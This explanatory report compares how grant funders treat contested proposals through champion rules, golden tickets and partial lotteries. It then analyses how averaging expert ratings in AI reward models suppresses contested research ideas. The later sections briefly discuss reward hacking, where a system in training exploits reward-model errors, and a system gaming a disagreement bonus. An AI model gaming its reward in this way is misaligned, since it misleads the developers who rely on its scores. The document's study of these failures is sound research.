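Venture capital firms provide a closer example of a champion rule, under which one strong supporter can secure funding despite others' doubts. *Investment Committee Voting and the Financing of Innovation* (Malenko, Nanda and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 55 of the largest US firms, and 35 responded. For seed investments, the earliest kind, 60% let a single partner go ahead whatever the others thought, and another 30% did so unless someone vetoed the deal. For the next stage, only 20% used a champion rule, and the share fell further for more mature companies.

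In the version of *Catching outliers* that *The Journal of Finance* accepted in 2024, Malenko, Nanda and colleagues report that the firms use the rule to catch exceptional companies. In their theoretical explanation, a company's value is the sum of several features, such as its team, product and market, and each partner can judge only some of them. The best voting rule then depends on how exceptional companies usually arise.

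If each feature's value has a heavy-tailed distribution, an exceptional total usually comes from one extraordinary feature. For example, suppose the chance that a feature is worth more than x is 1/x². A particular feature then has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being worth more than 100, while the chance that two particular features are both worth more than 50 is (1/2,500)², or about 1 in 6 million. Most partners will therefore see nothing special in an exceptional company, and a majority vote will often reject it.

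With a normal distribution, the comparison reverses. A particular feature is more than four standard deviations above average in about 1 in 32,000 cases, but two particular features are both more than two standard deviations above average in about 1 in 1,900. In that case, exceptional companies tend to be good in several ways, so several partners should be enthusiastic. This could explain why the firms require more agreement for mature companies, whose returns are less skewed.

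Malenko and colleagues also calculated an example with five partners and 25 investments. The chance that at least one investment would return ten times its cost or more was 55.7% under the champion rule, 20.2% under majority voting and 15% if all partners had to agree. These figures come from the model, not from the firms' actual returns. (One of the researchers, Matt Rhodes-Kropf, is an adviser to and investor in Correlation Ventures, which supplied some of the data.)

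The model assumes that partners disagree because they see different true features. If they all judged the same feature with random errors, the champion would often be the partner with the largest error. The model also requires partners to have similar goals, because they may otherwise champion projects that benefit them personally. Partners in a firm share an interest in its profits, but grant reviewers have no such stake in the projects they support.

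### A test with real investments

*How do Venture Capitalists (actually) make investment decisions?* (Fitzgerald and Ray, 2025) tested a champion rule, which ranks companies by their highest score, with data from a large US startup accelerator. The accelerator chose companies by their average score after a second interview. The study compared 48 companies that the accelerator chose but the champion rule would have rejected with 63 that the accelerator rejected but the champion rule would have chosen.

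The companies with the better averages were less likely to go out of business and more likely to raise further funding. But there was some evidence that the champions' favorites included more very large successes. We would expect this pattern if a champion rule makes the typical result worse but very large successes more likely.

However, the comparison is probably unfair to the champion rule. The accelerator had invested in all 48 companies in one group and none of the 63 in the other, so its money and support may have helped the first group survive. This makes the large successes among the rejected companies more striking, but the sample is too small to reliably estimate how often such successes happen.

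### Champion rules for grant reviewers

Goldstein and Kearney name the Gates Foundation's Grand Challenges Explorations as another champion-based funding program. A related idea is to give each reviewer a "golden ticket", or wildcard, that funds one proposal regardless of the other scores.

A ticket has an advantage over ranking by the highest score because it limits how many proposals reviewers can champion. If ten reviewers have one ticket each, they can fund at most ten proposals this way, and each reviewer has to decide which proposal deserves it most. A ticket also lets a reviewer separate the best proposal in years from others that merely deserve top marks, which is impossible on a scale with a maximum score. Tickets would work better if reviewers could keep unused ones for the next round, because otherwise someone with a weak batch might use theirs on a mediocre proposal.

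### Favoritism and personal taste

Any rule that gives one person more power also gives more weight to that person's biases. At the accelerator, Fitzgerald and Ray found that judges working alone gave 8–11% higher scores to founders who shared their gender, ethnicity or university. The bias was concentrated among companies without revenue or with first-time founders, where judges had less solid information. Reviewers of unusual research proposals often have less solid information too.

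The bias was no longer detectable after judges had interviewed founders together and discussed them. The interviews also gave the judges new information, so discussion may not fully explain the change. Still, the result suggests a useful compromise in which champions must explain a choice to colleagues before making it but don't need their agreement. ARPA-E has a similar practice. According to the National Academies, its directors expect rigorous criticism of their ideas, and several said the worst response to a pitch was for nobody to challenge it. ARPA-E also assigns a proposal to another director when the usual one has a conflict of interest.

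Discussion won't help if a director has an honest blind spot. Goldstein and Kearney found that some directors mix safe and risky projects, while others prefer high risk throughout. An applicant whose idea doesn't suit the director may have no one else to apply to, whereas a panel contains several points of view. Having more than one independent decision-maker would reduce this problem. If one qualified director in five would fund an idea, its chance of funding is 20% with one director but 49% with three who can each fund it independently.

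ARPA-E's directors serve three-year terms, so applicants can eventually try someone new. With such short terms, directors also don't have to make safe choices to protect a long career at the agency.

### Accountability and established names

Public agencies have to justify their choices to applicants and politicians, and a ranking is easier to defend than one person's judgment. In the 1940s, grant managers at the US Office of Naval Research made the decisions and sometimes asked a colleague for a second opinion. Political pressure later shifted power from staff to reviewers, according to research that Goldstein and Kearney cite. An agency that wants to give staff more discretion could require them to record why they passed over a higher-scoring proposal. ARPA-E already has the reviewers' comments and the applicants' replies, so an outsider could check whether the stated reason was plausible.

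In the ARPA-E data, scores for a proposal's technical merit and likely impact predicted selection, but scores for the applicants' qualifications had little or no relationship to it. This is some evidence against another possible criticism, that managers favor people they have heard of. A director could still favor famous applicants for reasons that these scores don't capture.

The concern is more serious for schemes that fund people. HHMI looked for scientists who already had a major paper of their own, and candidates had to be nominated by a university, which could nominate only a few. Such a scheme can free successful scientists to try unusual ideas, but it doesn't help unknown scientists with the same ideas.

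### More discretion at NIH

NIH staff also have more discretion now that the institutes no longer rely on paylines, but they may not use it as ARPA-E's directors do. ARPA-E was created by law to pursue work that industry avoids because of technical and financial uncertainty, and the agency encourages its directors to take risks. Goldstein and Kearney point out that the directors could still have funded only proposals that reviewers rated highly on average.

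Giving managers discretion can also hurt contested proposals. NIH staff with tight budgets might drop them, as the scientists in Carson and colleagues' experiment did, and these proposals would then do worse than under a strict ranking by average score. An NIH institute that wants to support contested proposals could set aside part of its budget for applications with at least one strong supporter, including some that the panel never discussed.

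## Do funding lotteries protect unusual proposals?

Partial lotteries probably give unusual proposals a somewhat better chance, but only if they pass the review before the draw. Several funders now award some grants this way and have studied who applies, who wins and whether applicants accept the result. The main evaluations did not measure whether applications or funded projects became more novel.

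### Where the draw comes in

In the most common form of partial lottery, reviewers reject proposals below some standard and the funder draws at random from the rest. *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (Goldberg, Fanti and Shah, 2025) lists the European Research Council and several other funders that do this. Some funders instead rank the proposals and use a draw only for those near the funding line. Barnett and colleagues mention a proposed system that would use a draw only for proposals on which reviewers can't agree.

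Suppose a funder has 100 proposals and money for 20. The table shows the chance of funding for the proposals ranked 20th, 35th and 80th by average score.

| Rule | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 (average 4.0) | 5, 5, 5, 2, 1 (average 3.6) | 5, 2, 2, 2, 2 (average 2.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fund the top 20 by average | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Draw 20 from the 40 that average at least 3.5 | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Draw 20 from the 25 that average at least 3.8 | 80% | 0% | 0% |
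| Fund the top 15, then draw 5 from the next 10 | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Fund the top 10, then draw 10 from 25 others with split scores and at least one 5 | 0% | 40% | 40% |

A lottery helps the proposal with three supporters only if the screening before the draw is lenient. The proposal with a single supporter has no chance unless the funder sets money aside for proposals with split scores, which leaves less for proposals like the one with five 4s.

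The Swiss National Science Foundation uses a more refined method to decide which proposals are near the funding line. As Goldberg and colleagues describe it, a statistical model estimates each proposal's quality and a range of uncertainty around that estimate. The foundation funds proposals whose whole range is above the line, rejects those whose whole range is below it, and chooses among the rest by lottery. If the model assumes that all proposals are equally hard to judge, disagreement among a proposal's reviewers does not widen its range.

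Goldberg and colleagues mention a simpler range, from a proposal's lowest score to its highest. With that range, a proposal scoring 5, 5, 5, 2 and 1 would always enter the draw. But so would one scoring 5, 5, 5, 5 and 1, which averages 4.2 and would have won outright in the example, so a contested proposal can also lose a guaranteed grant under this rule.

### The check before the draw

In the influential *Research Funding*, Fang and Casadevall (2016) argue for lotteries on the grounds that review panels can't accurately pick out the best proposals and that low paylines magnify the effect of reviewers' biases. Valdivia, who builds on their scheme, describes it as having two stages. Peer review identifies the proposals with merit, and a lottery then distributes the grants among them. Fang and Casadevall's case is an argument rather than a mathematical model, and it assumes that reviewers can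 recognize good proposals even though they can't rank them. That assumption is least likely to hold for contested proposals, because their reviewers disagree about whether the work deserves funding at all.

The Health Research Council of New Zealand has used a lottery since 2013 for its Explorer Grants, which support potentially transformative ideas. Three panel members, who don't know the applicant's name, vote on whether the idea is transformative and viable, and two yes votes put it in the draw. *The acceptability of using a lottery to allocate research funding* (Liu, Choy and colleagues, 2020) reports that panels rejected 308 of the 394 applications submitted up to 2019. Of the remaining 86, 56 won funding and 30 lost the draw. In 2016 and 2018, every application that passed the vote was funded, so the lottery had no effect on the outcome.

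A vote avoids the ceiling on the scoring scale, but it still disadvantages ideas that only a minority of reviewers support. If a share p of qualified reviewers would vote yes, the chance that at least two of three do is 3p² − 2p³. An idea that a third of reviewers support passes 26% of the time, while one that 90% support passes 97% of the time. If a single yes were enough, the idea with one-third support would pass 70% of the time.

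Such a lenient check would let in many more proposals. In four sections of a Swiss call, 53 of 239 unfunded proposals had at least one vote above the funding line (Wang, 2026, *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket*).

The Volkswagen Foundation, a private German funder, ran Experiment!, a scheme for risky ideas in science and engineering. Knoke, in *Everyone is equal in the lottery drum*, explains that staff first cut each round to 80 to 120 applications. A jury then chose the best 15 to 20, and from 2017 the foundation drew the same number again by lot from all those the jury considered fundable. Those later rounds each attracted about 600 to 800 applications, so staff removed at least four fifths of them before the jury met.

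### Less work for applicants

One argument for lotteries, separate from any effect on novelty, is that they would reduce the time scientists spend on applications. Gross and Bergstrom (2019), in *Contest models highlight inherent inefficiencies of scientific funding competitions*, model grant applications as a contest. They assume that a funder wants proposals only as a way to find the best ideas, so time spent writing them is a loss to research. A university account quoted in Marginal Revolution's *How to reform scientific grants?* (2019) gives the example of a draw among the top 40% of proposals. Applicants then face a lower bar, but clearing it earns them only a chance of funding, and the model predicts that they will spend less time on their applications.

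For example, if a grant is worth 100 days of research, an applicant might rationally spend up to 100 days on a proposal that is certain to win. If the proposal can earn only a one-in-two chance of the grant, the limit falls to 50 days. The prediction depends on applicants responding to this incentive, and most in New Zealand said they did not. Of the 126 applicants who answered the Health Research Council's survey, 75% said they spent the same time as they otherwise would have and 16% said they spent less. Liu and colleagues think this is because applicants still had to convince a panel.

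A lottery can also attract more applicants. The British Academy, which funds the humanities and social sciences, began drawing lots for its small research grants in 2022. About 60% of applications pass its quality check and enter the draw. Applications have risen by about 70%, according to the British Academy's *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025). Each applicant would have to spend about 40% less time applying than before to keep the total time the same.

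A German foundation for innovation in university teaching saved more effort by holding the draw before peer review. In 2024, it drew 500 of 5,792 eligible short outlines and asked only those applicants for full proposals (Luebber, Krach and colleagues, 2025, *Lottery before peer review is associated with increased female representation*). Reviewers then chose 152 of the 461 proposals that arrived. Luebber and colleagues estimate that this cost 68% less than reviewing full proposals from everyone likely to submit one. However, an unusual idea that is drawn still has to pass ordinary review.

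### Removing bias

Lotteries could help novel proposals by reducing the influence of biased scores. A lottery removes bias only from the final selection, but it also lets the funder lower the score needed to qualify, and a scoring penalty for novelty usually does less damage when that threshold is low.

Suppose average scores follow a normal distribution, and reviewers mark down a small group of novel proposals by half a standard deviation. A funder whose cutoff admits the top 20% of ordinary proposals will fund only 9% of the novel ones. If the funder instead lowers the cutoff so that 60% of ordinary proposals pass, then funds a random third of all the proposals that pass, it will still fund 20% of the ordinary proposals but 13% of the novel ones. The lottery reduces the effect of the markdown but doesn't eliminate it. If the novel proposals deserved their low scores, the same change would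 fund more weak projects.

Funders' data show which researchers benefit from lotteries, but not whether novel ideas do. After the British Academy introduced its draw, the share of applications from researchers of Asian heritage rose from 13% to 19%, and their share of awards rose from 11% to 17%. Their share of awards stayed two percentage points below their share of applications, so most of the gain seems to have come from more of them applying. The remaining gap must come from the quality check or from chance.

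After the Volkswagen Foundation introduced a lottery, women's share of awards rose from one in six to one in four. Early-career researchers and small fields also gained, according to *Insights on Partial Randomization in Research Funding* (2025) from DORA, an initiative to reform research assessment. But the foundation nearly doubled the number of awards at the same time, which may also have helped these groups. And a project in a small field isn't necessarily novel.

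### Do scientists propose bolder ideas?

If scientists hold back unusual ideas because they expect reviewers to reject them, a lottery might persuade them to apply. The evidence for this is mostly opinion. Röbbecke and Simon (2023), in *Riskante Forschung und teilrandomisierte Begutachtungsverfahren*, surveyed 123 scientists who had won Volkswagen's Experiment! grants, and 77% agreed that lotteries encourage applications for risky research. The survey did not include rejected applicants, who may have been less positive.

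In New Zealand, 25% of respondents said the possibility of a draw had affected how they approached or wrote their application. The change could have been a bolder idea or just different wording. One applicant concentrated on explaining how the project met the definition of transformative research.

Other features of these schemes may matter more than the lottery. The funder of Experiment! asked for three anonymous pages and did not want evidence of earlier work on the idea. Grantees told Röbbecke and Simon that this format suited risky research better than long applications with detailed methods and milestones. A funder could make the same changes without a lottery.

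The draw also leaves applicants with a reason to propose ordinary work. In the example above, a novel proposal's chance of funding rises from 9% to 13%, but an ordinary one still has a 20% chance. Someone with one idea of each kind would do better to submit the ordinary one, unless the novel idea was worth much more to them.

The Volkswagen Foundation could test whether using a lottery attracts bolder applications, because it ran the scheme for four rounds without a lottery and four with one. Experts who did not know the year could rate the novelty of a sample of proposals from each period.

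### What a draw gives up

Random choice ignores any useful information in the scores. Wang estimated the resulting loss using 10,625 papers that the ICLR conference rejected between 2017 and 2024, leaving out 2020. He compared ways of choosing the extra papers if the conference had accepted 10% more each year. He measured each paper's citations over two years as a percentile among submissions from the same year.

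| How to choose the extra papers | Citation percentile compared with a random draw | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Highest average score | +6.6 | +4.1 to +8.7 |
| Highest single score | +5.6 | +3.6 to +8.5 |
| Largest variance | +1.9 | −0.3 to +4.3 |
| One unusually strong supporter | −1.1 | −3.6 to +1.0 |

The average score's advantage is about a quarter of the standard deviation of the citation percentiles. This probably overstates what a funder would lose by using a lottery, because Wang's draw included every rejected paper, while funders usually remove the weakest proposals first. Wang could not find citation records for about three in ten of the papers. He also measured average citations, which might not reveal that a rule found more of the rare successes.

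Using a lottery near the funding line may lose little. Wang reports that a US stimulus law let NIH's heart institute fund 165 grants that had missed its funding line. Their citation impact per dollar was not detectably different from that of 458 grants that had met it.

At the Volkswagen Foundation, 60% of the projects chosen by the jury and 60% of those drawn at random led to publications. Each group had only about 60 projects, so a true gap of 15 percentage points could easily have gone unnoticed. The jury's favorites were also entered in the lottery, which may have made the groups more alike.

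A draw also discards a champion's knowledge. Wang's last row suggests that little is lost, since papers with one unusually enthusiastic reviewer did about as well as papers chosen at random. (He measured enthusiasm by the gap between a paper's two highest scores, adjusted for its average and number of reviewers.) But those reviewers only gave scores. A reviewer with a single golden ticket, or a program director who has questioned the applicants, may know things that a score does not record.

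Goldberg and colleagues prove more generally that a funder with a complete and correct statistical model of how scores relate to quality never needs a lottery to maximize the expected value of its choices. The expected value of a lottery is an average of the expected values of the selections it could produce, so it can't exceed the highest of them.

Their case for randomness applies to funders who don't trust any such model. Suppose two proposals compete for one grant and the evidence can't show which is better. Picking either one outright may be wrong, but a coin toss guarantees the better proposal a 50% chance. This protects the funder against a bad mistake, whether or not either proposal is unusual.

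### Will people accept it?

Scientists accept lotteries more readily for small, speculative grants than for research funding in general. In the New Zealand survey, 63% approved of the lottery for Explorer Grants, but only 40% would accept one for other types of grant. Among earlier applicants whose results were known, 78% of winners approved, compared with 44% of those the panel had rejected. Applicants to the German teaching foundation were almost evenly split between its lottery and conventional review, and most thought conventional review was fairer.

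The Volkswagen Foundation received no complaints from applicants, according to DORA, but some researchers at a conference it held in 2022 warned that lotteries would make funding arbitrary. Swiss fellowship panels used the draw for only 8 of 134 applications, and reservations among panel members faded over time, according to *Face-to-face panel meetings versus remote evaluation of fellowship applications*. All this evidence comes from people inside the research system, and taxpayers might react differently.

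### Learning from random awards

A fair test of contested proposals needs random selection, which a lottery provides. Applicants who win the draw should resemble those who lose, so later differences between the two groups show what the grant achieved.

The New Zealand scheme is too small for this, because only 30 applications lost the draw in seven years. The British Academy's much larger scheme made 212 awards from 1,200 applications in its 2025 round. If 60% passed the check as usual, about 500 fundable projects missed out by chance. If a fifth of the winners were contested, the Academy would need about five rounds to collect the 200 contested projects required for the smaller study described earlier. It would also have to keep each assessor's verdict and admit to the draw some proposals that only one assessor supported.

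## What does averaging do when expert ratings train an AI system?

Averaging can do more harm in training than in a grant competition, because training can nearly eliminate a whole kind of idea whose average rating is modestly lower. This is mathematically clear for an idealized system, but nobody seems to have directly measured what happens to contested research ideas.

### From ratings to a reward

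An AI system first writes research ideas or reports, and experts rate some of them. The developer then trains a reward model to predict the rating a text would get. The system writes many new ideas, the reward model scores them, and the developer adjusts the system to produce more ideas like the high-scoring ones. Experts need to rate only the first batch, so people may never read most of the ideas that shape the system.

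Some developers average the ratings before training. *AlphaResearch* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2025) used 24,445 ICLR conference submissions to train a model that predicts a paper's average review score from its abstract. The training data therefore doesn't include how much a paper's reviewers disagreed.

Skipping that step makes little difference. Suppose the developer gives the model every rating separately and minimizes the squared error. The model sees the same text each time and can make only one prediction for it, and the squared errors are smallest when that prediction is the average. (Minimizing the absolute error would give the median instead.)

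Yu and colleagues used their model as a filter that discarded any idea with a predicted score of 5.5 or less. In a test on packing circles into a square, it discarded 151 ideas, 43 of which (28.5%) would have led to a working program. Yu and colleagues count the other 108 as correct rejections, an accuracy of 71.5%. But they also report that only 28.9% of attempts on this problem ran successfully. If that figure covers the ideas that passed the filter, the filter was no better than chance at recognizing workable ones.

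Training changes the idea generator itself, whereas a filter leaves it able to produce a similar idea in the next round.

### How training magnifies a gap

Suppose 40% of experts rate idea X at 9 and 60% rate it at 2, while every expert rates idea Y at 6. A reward model fitted by squared error predicts 4.8 for X and 6 for Y. The effect of that gap depends on how far the developer lets the system move from its starting point. The standard objective is to maximize

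average reward − b × departure from the starting model.

The departure is the average, over the ideas the trained system produces, of log(new probability / old probability). A larger b restrains the system more. At the optimum, moving a little probability from one idea to another cannot improve the total, which means that

reward − b × log(new probability / old probability)

must be the same for every idea. Setting the expressions for X and Y equal and rearranging gives

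new odds of Y over X = old odds × exp((6 − 4.8)/b).

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) states the general result that each idea's new probability is proportional to its old probability times exp(reward/b). The table shows how this changes X's probability if the system originally produced only X and Y, equally often.

| b | Odds of Y over X after training | Share of ideas that are X |
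|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 to 1 | 23% |
| 0.5 | 11 to 1 | 8% |
| 0.2 | 403 to 1 | 0.25% |
| 0.1 | about 163,000 to 1 | 0.0006% |

Funders who prefer Y to X reject one proposal, but training lowers the odds of every idea that the reward model scores like X. The probability of X never reaches zero, but at b = 0.2, someone who asks the trained system for 100 ideas has a 78% chance of seeing no X.

Combining the ratings differently would change which idea disappears. If payoffs double with each point, X is worth as much as an idea that everyone rates at about 7.7. Training on that figure favors X over Y by about 5 to 1 at b = 1 and by nearly 4,800 to 1 at b = 0.2. To keep both kinds of idea, the developer needs a larger b or some other way of preserving variety.

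The values of b in this example don't carry over directly to real systems, which often rescale rewards. Kale, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) set b at 0.01 in *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact*, but their system writes ideas in groups of four, and they subtract the group's average reward from each idea's reward and divide by the group's standard deviation. In a group of two Xs and two Ys, the rescaled rewards are −1 and +1 whether the original gap is 1.2, as in this example, or 0.12, so a slight disadvantage can affect training as much as a large one.

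Systems can also lose variety among equally good ideas. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how trained systems often settle on a few of the many solutions that would earn nearly the same reward. According to *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a small b encourages this when the system can't represent the ideal mixture of outputs exactly, because the system then scores best by concentrating on a few safe outputs. A larger b has a drawback too. In *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025), the restraint preserved some variety but lowered accuracy on the training tasks.

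A developer may not notice the loss. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) points out that scores for single outputs can't reveal it, since each remaining output may be excellent. The developer has to examine many outputs together. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) does this by comparing the distribution of AI-written ideas with that of ideas in human papers.

### When experts choose between two ideas

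Developers often ask people which of two outputs is better instead of asking for a rating. The usual model then gives each idea a value u and assumes that

chance of choosing A over B = e^u(A) / (e^u(A) + e^u(B)).

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) examines what this model learns from people who disagree. If the developer pools everyone's choices and compares all pairs equally often, the model ranks ideas by Borda count, a voting score that here amounts to an idea's average chance of being chosen over each of the others. If the model is instead trained on ratings with squared error, it learns the mean rating.

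Pooled choices don't record how strongly each expert prefers one idea to another. The 40% of experts who give X a 9 would choose it over Y just as often if they thought it deserved only a 7. The ranking also depends on which other ideas are in the comparison, as adding a third idea to the example shows.

| Third idea | X's average chance of winning | Y's average chance of winning | Ranked higher |
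|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 60% | Y |
| One that every expert rates at 4 | 40% | 80% | Y |
| One that every expert rates at 7 | 40% | 30% | X |

In the last row, X ranks above Y even though most experts prefer Y and Y has the higher mean. X's supporters still choose it when the competition is strong, while Y loses to the third idea every time. So pairwise choices don't always hurt contested ideas more than averaging does, and they may even help when the other candidates are good.

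Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the two methods agree when ratings of every idea vary in the same way around that idea's mean. Contested ideas break that condition. They also prove that no method can always recover the mean ranking from choices alone, however many there are.

Their remedy is to train a model that predicts a range of values for each output instead of a single number. They tried it on a chatbot dataset in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, without telling the model which was which. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer higher on 25% of prompts designed to trick a chatbot. This fell to 13% when one version of the new model ranked answers by the low end of its predicted range, with a small loss of accuracy on helpfulness. A developer who wanted to keep ideas like X could rank by the high end. But Siththaranjan and colleagues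 treat careless choices as one cause of a wide range, so the range alone doesn't show whether a disagreement is principled.

### Disagreement among reward models

Some developers train several reward models on the same set of ratings, varying the random starting point or the sample of the data each model uses. The spread of the models' predictions for an idea shows how much the estimate depends on these variations. This is different from the spread of the experts' ratings, as the invented figures below illustrate.

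| | Experts' ratings | Predictions of five reward models |
|---|---|---|
| X, when experts have rated thousands of similar ideas | 40% give a 9 and 60% give a 2 (standard deviation 3.4) | 4.7, 4.8, 4.8, 4.8, 4.9 (standard deviation 0.07) |
| Z, a new kind of idea that experts have not yet rated | All would give a 6 (standard deviation 0) | 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 (standard deviation 1.6) |

The models' predictions for X are similar because all the models were trained to predict the average rating, which is 4.8 for such ideas. Their predictions for Z vary because they have too little data on ideas like it. Having experts rate more of those ideas would reduce that variation, but more ratings would not make the experts agree about X.

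Developers usually treat disagreement among reward models as a warning, because a system in training searches for outputs with high predicted rewards, and some of these are high only because the reward model is wrong. Exploiting such errors is called reward hacking. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes two defenses: using the lowest prediction, or subtracting a multiple of the variance from the average prediction. For Z, the lowest prediction is 4, and subtracting half the variance from the average gives 4.75. At b = 0.2, that 1.25-point deduction makes Z about 500 times rarer relative to a familiar idea rated 6, while X loses almost nothing. These defenses therefore penalize unfamiliar ideas, whether or not experts would disagree about them.

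The penalty may be justified, because a system trained on the average prediction soon finds outputs that fool some of the models but not all, as *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) explains. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that averaging over more models reduces reward hacking, at least when their errors are independent enough to cancel. But models trained on similar data tend to share some mistakes, so *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) concludes that even fairly diverse groups of models don't eliminate reward hacking.

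The opposite practice is to add the disagreement to the reward, so that the system explores ideas the models can't yet score reliably. With half the variance added, Z scores 7.25 and becomes about 500 times more common instead of 500 times rarer. This makes sense while experts are still rating the new ideas, because their ratings will correct the models. Without new ratings, the system would be rewarded just for producing ideas that make the models disagree.

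Disagreement among models may also be a poor guide to which ideas experts should rate next. In early work cited in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, Gleave and Irving (2022) used such disagreement to choose which examples people should label for a language reward model, and did no better than choosing at random.

### Ratings before and after the research is done

Even predicting experts' ratings perfectly helps only if the ratings reflect something about the research. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) asked 49 researchers in natural language processing to write one idea each and generated matching ideas with the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. An AI model rewrote all the ideas in the same style, and 79 researchers reviewed them without knowing who had written them.

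Reviewers rated the AI ideas as more novel than the human ones (5.64 against 4.84 out of 10) but gave both similar overall scores (4.85 and 4.68). Across all ideas, the overall score correlated at 0.73 with novelty and 0.85 with excitement, but only at 0.10 with feasibility. A system trained on these overall scores would learn to produce ideas that sound novel and exciting, with little reward for making them feasible. This result is compatible with the penalty on very novel proposals at the medical school, because the reviewers here judged novelty themselves and may have called an idea novel partly because they liked it.

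The reviewers also disagreed a great deal. When Si and colleagues used half of each idea's reviewers to pick the best and worst quarters of the ideas, the other half agreed 56% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. A reward model trained on many ideas can average out much of this noise, but it also learns any taste the reviewers share, and it will give an idea that goes against that taste the same low score every time.

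The AI system's ideas were repetitive even without training on research ratings. Of the 4,000 ideas it generated on each topic, only about 200 were distinct by Si and colleagues' measure of similarity. Training on average ratings would start with a system whose ideas already varied little.

In a follow-up study, *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers to carry out randomly assigned ideas, 19 by humans and 24 by AI. Each researcher spent about 100 hours and wrote a short paper, which other experts reviewed without knowing where the idea came from.

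| Score out of 10 | Human ideas, before and after | AI ideas, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Excitement | 4.40, 4.48 | 5.65, 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83, 4.78 | 6.00, 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60, 3.97 | 5.38, 3.41 |

The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on every measure that the two studies shared. The AI ideas finished slightly behind, but there were so few projects that this difference could be chance. An idea's score beforehand was mostly a weak predictor of its score afterwards, and for AI ideas the correlation for excitement was moderately negative. Newer models may write ideas whose scores fall less. The result is still a serious warning about training on ratings of untested ideas, because the reward would be based on ratings from the stage when experts were most impressed by ideas that later disappointed them.

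### Training on citations and results

Several teams have replaced ratings with signs of later success. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained an AI judge on about 720,000 pairs of papers from the same field and period to predict which had more citations. They then used such a judge to train a system that proposes follow-up ideas. The system writes several ideas at once, the judge compares every pair, and each idea's reward is the share of comparisons it wins.

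A paper with passionate supporters and many detractors can do better on citations than on average ratings, because scientists who build on it add citations, while those who think it worthless usually add nothing. But the judge's training labels record only which paper had more citations, so a thousandfold lead counts the same as a modest one. The judge also has to pick a winner from each pair. If ideas like Y beat ideas like X in 60% of the training pairs, a judge trained to be right as often as possible will choose Y every time.

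Three other AI models preferred the larger trained system's ideas to the untrained version's in 81.5% of cases. The figure was already 73% when Tong and colleagues trained the system with a judge that had not learned from citations, so most of the improvement did not depend on citation training. The citation-trained judge was good at predicting which of two ICLR papers had received better review scores, which suggests that it had learned preferences much like those of reviewers. Nobody carried out the ideas, and Tong and colleagues leave recognizing distinctive and diverse ideas to future work.

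Kale and colleagues sorted papers into five categories by citations per year, from almost none to 40 or more, and trained a reward model to predict the category. The model was right 48% of the time, compared with 28% for GPT-5. The rewards for the five categories are 0, 1.25, 2.5, 3.75 and 5. This scale also has a ceiling, so a paper with 4,000 citations a year gets the same reward as one with 40.

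The reward also depends on a single predicted category. Suppose an idea has a 40% chance of reaching the top category and a 60% chance of getting almost no citations. Its expected citation count is at least 16 a year, enough for the second-highest category. But the lowest category is both the most likely and the median, so a model that predicts either one gives the idea a reward of 0. Averaging the rewards over the possible categories would give it a reward of 2. After training, AI judges rated 52% of the system's ideas as having impact, up from 31%, but that overall figure doesn't show whether risky ideas like this one became rarer.

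Experimental results are another possible training signal. Running an experiment for every idea costs too much, so *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) describes training a system on the improvement another model predicts. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) describes training a model to predict which of two ideas will work better. These methods avoid rewarding an idea just because reviewers like it, but they suit only research whose success can be measured soon.

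### One reward model for each expert

A developer could also train a separate system on each expert's ratings instead of pooling them. In the example, 40% of the experts prefer X to Y by 3 points, and the others prefer Y by 4. Systems trained on the first group's ratings will mostly produce X, and the rest will mostly produce Y. Together, they will produce X about 39% of the time at b = 1 and 40% at b = 0.2. A single system trained on the average would produce X 0.25% of the time at b = 0.2.

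In *TIGER*, Gu, Lin and colleagues (2026) built systems of this kind for two PhD researchers and three AI models acting as researchers, each of whom rated the same 2,000 ideas. Every reward model predicted its own researcher's preferences better than the other models did, but sometimes only slightly. One PhD researcher's model ordered 76.6% of that researcher's pairs correctly, compared with 74.7% for the model trained on the other PhD researcher's ratings. Models trained on the AI raters' scores ordered 54% to 67% correctly, perhaps partly because they had different inputs. Replacing human experts with AI raters could therefore change a system's rankings more than replacing one of these researchers with the other.

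The differences also appeared in the ideas the systems wrote. In comparisons between systems trained for different AI raters, each rater preferred its own system's ideas at least 63% of the time. The evidence from human raters is weaker, because the two PhD researchers preferred their own system's ideas to those of GPT-4.1, an older general-purpose model, by margins that could easily be chance, one in 19 of 30 comparisons and the other in 17 of 30.

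Training a separate system on each expert's ratings would require many ratings from each person, and it would preserve the expert's mistakes along with the insights. Someone would still have to decide which ideas to pursue, but they would do so after the ideas exist, when people can read them and argue about them.

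## What happens when disagreement itself is rewarded?

Authors who gain from split scores have a reason to write things that divide reviewers, whether or not the ideas are good. This doesn't require bad intent, since an AI system trained on a reward for disagreement will tend to produce disagreement in whatever way is easiest.

No published study appears to have tested a disagreement bonus on a system that writes research ideas. *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science* (2026) instead rewards originality, relevance and feasibility. In *Debate as Reward* (2026), a panel of AI judges argues about each idea and returns a single yes or no. The case against a disagreement bonus therefore rests on arithmetic and on evidence from systems that reward something similar.

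### How large a bonus is too large?

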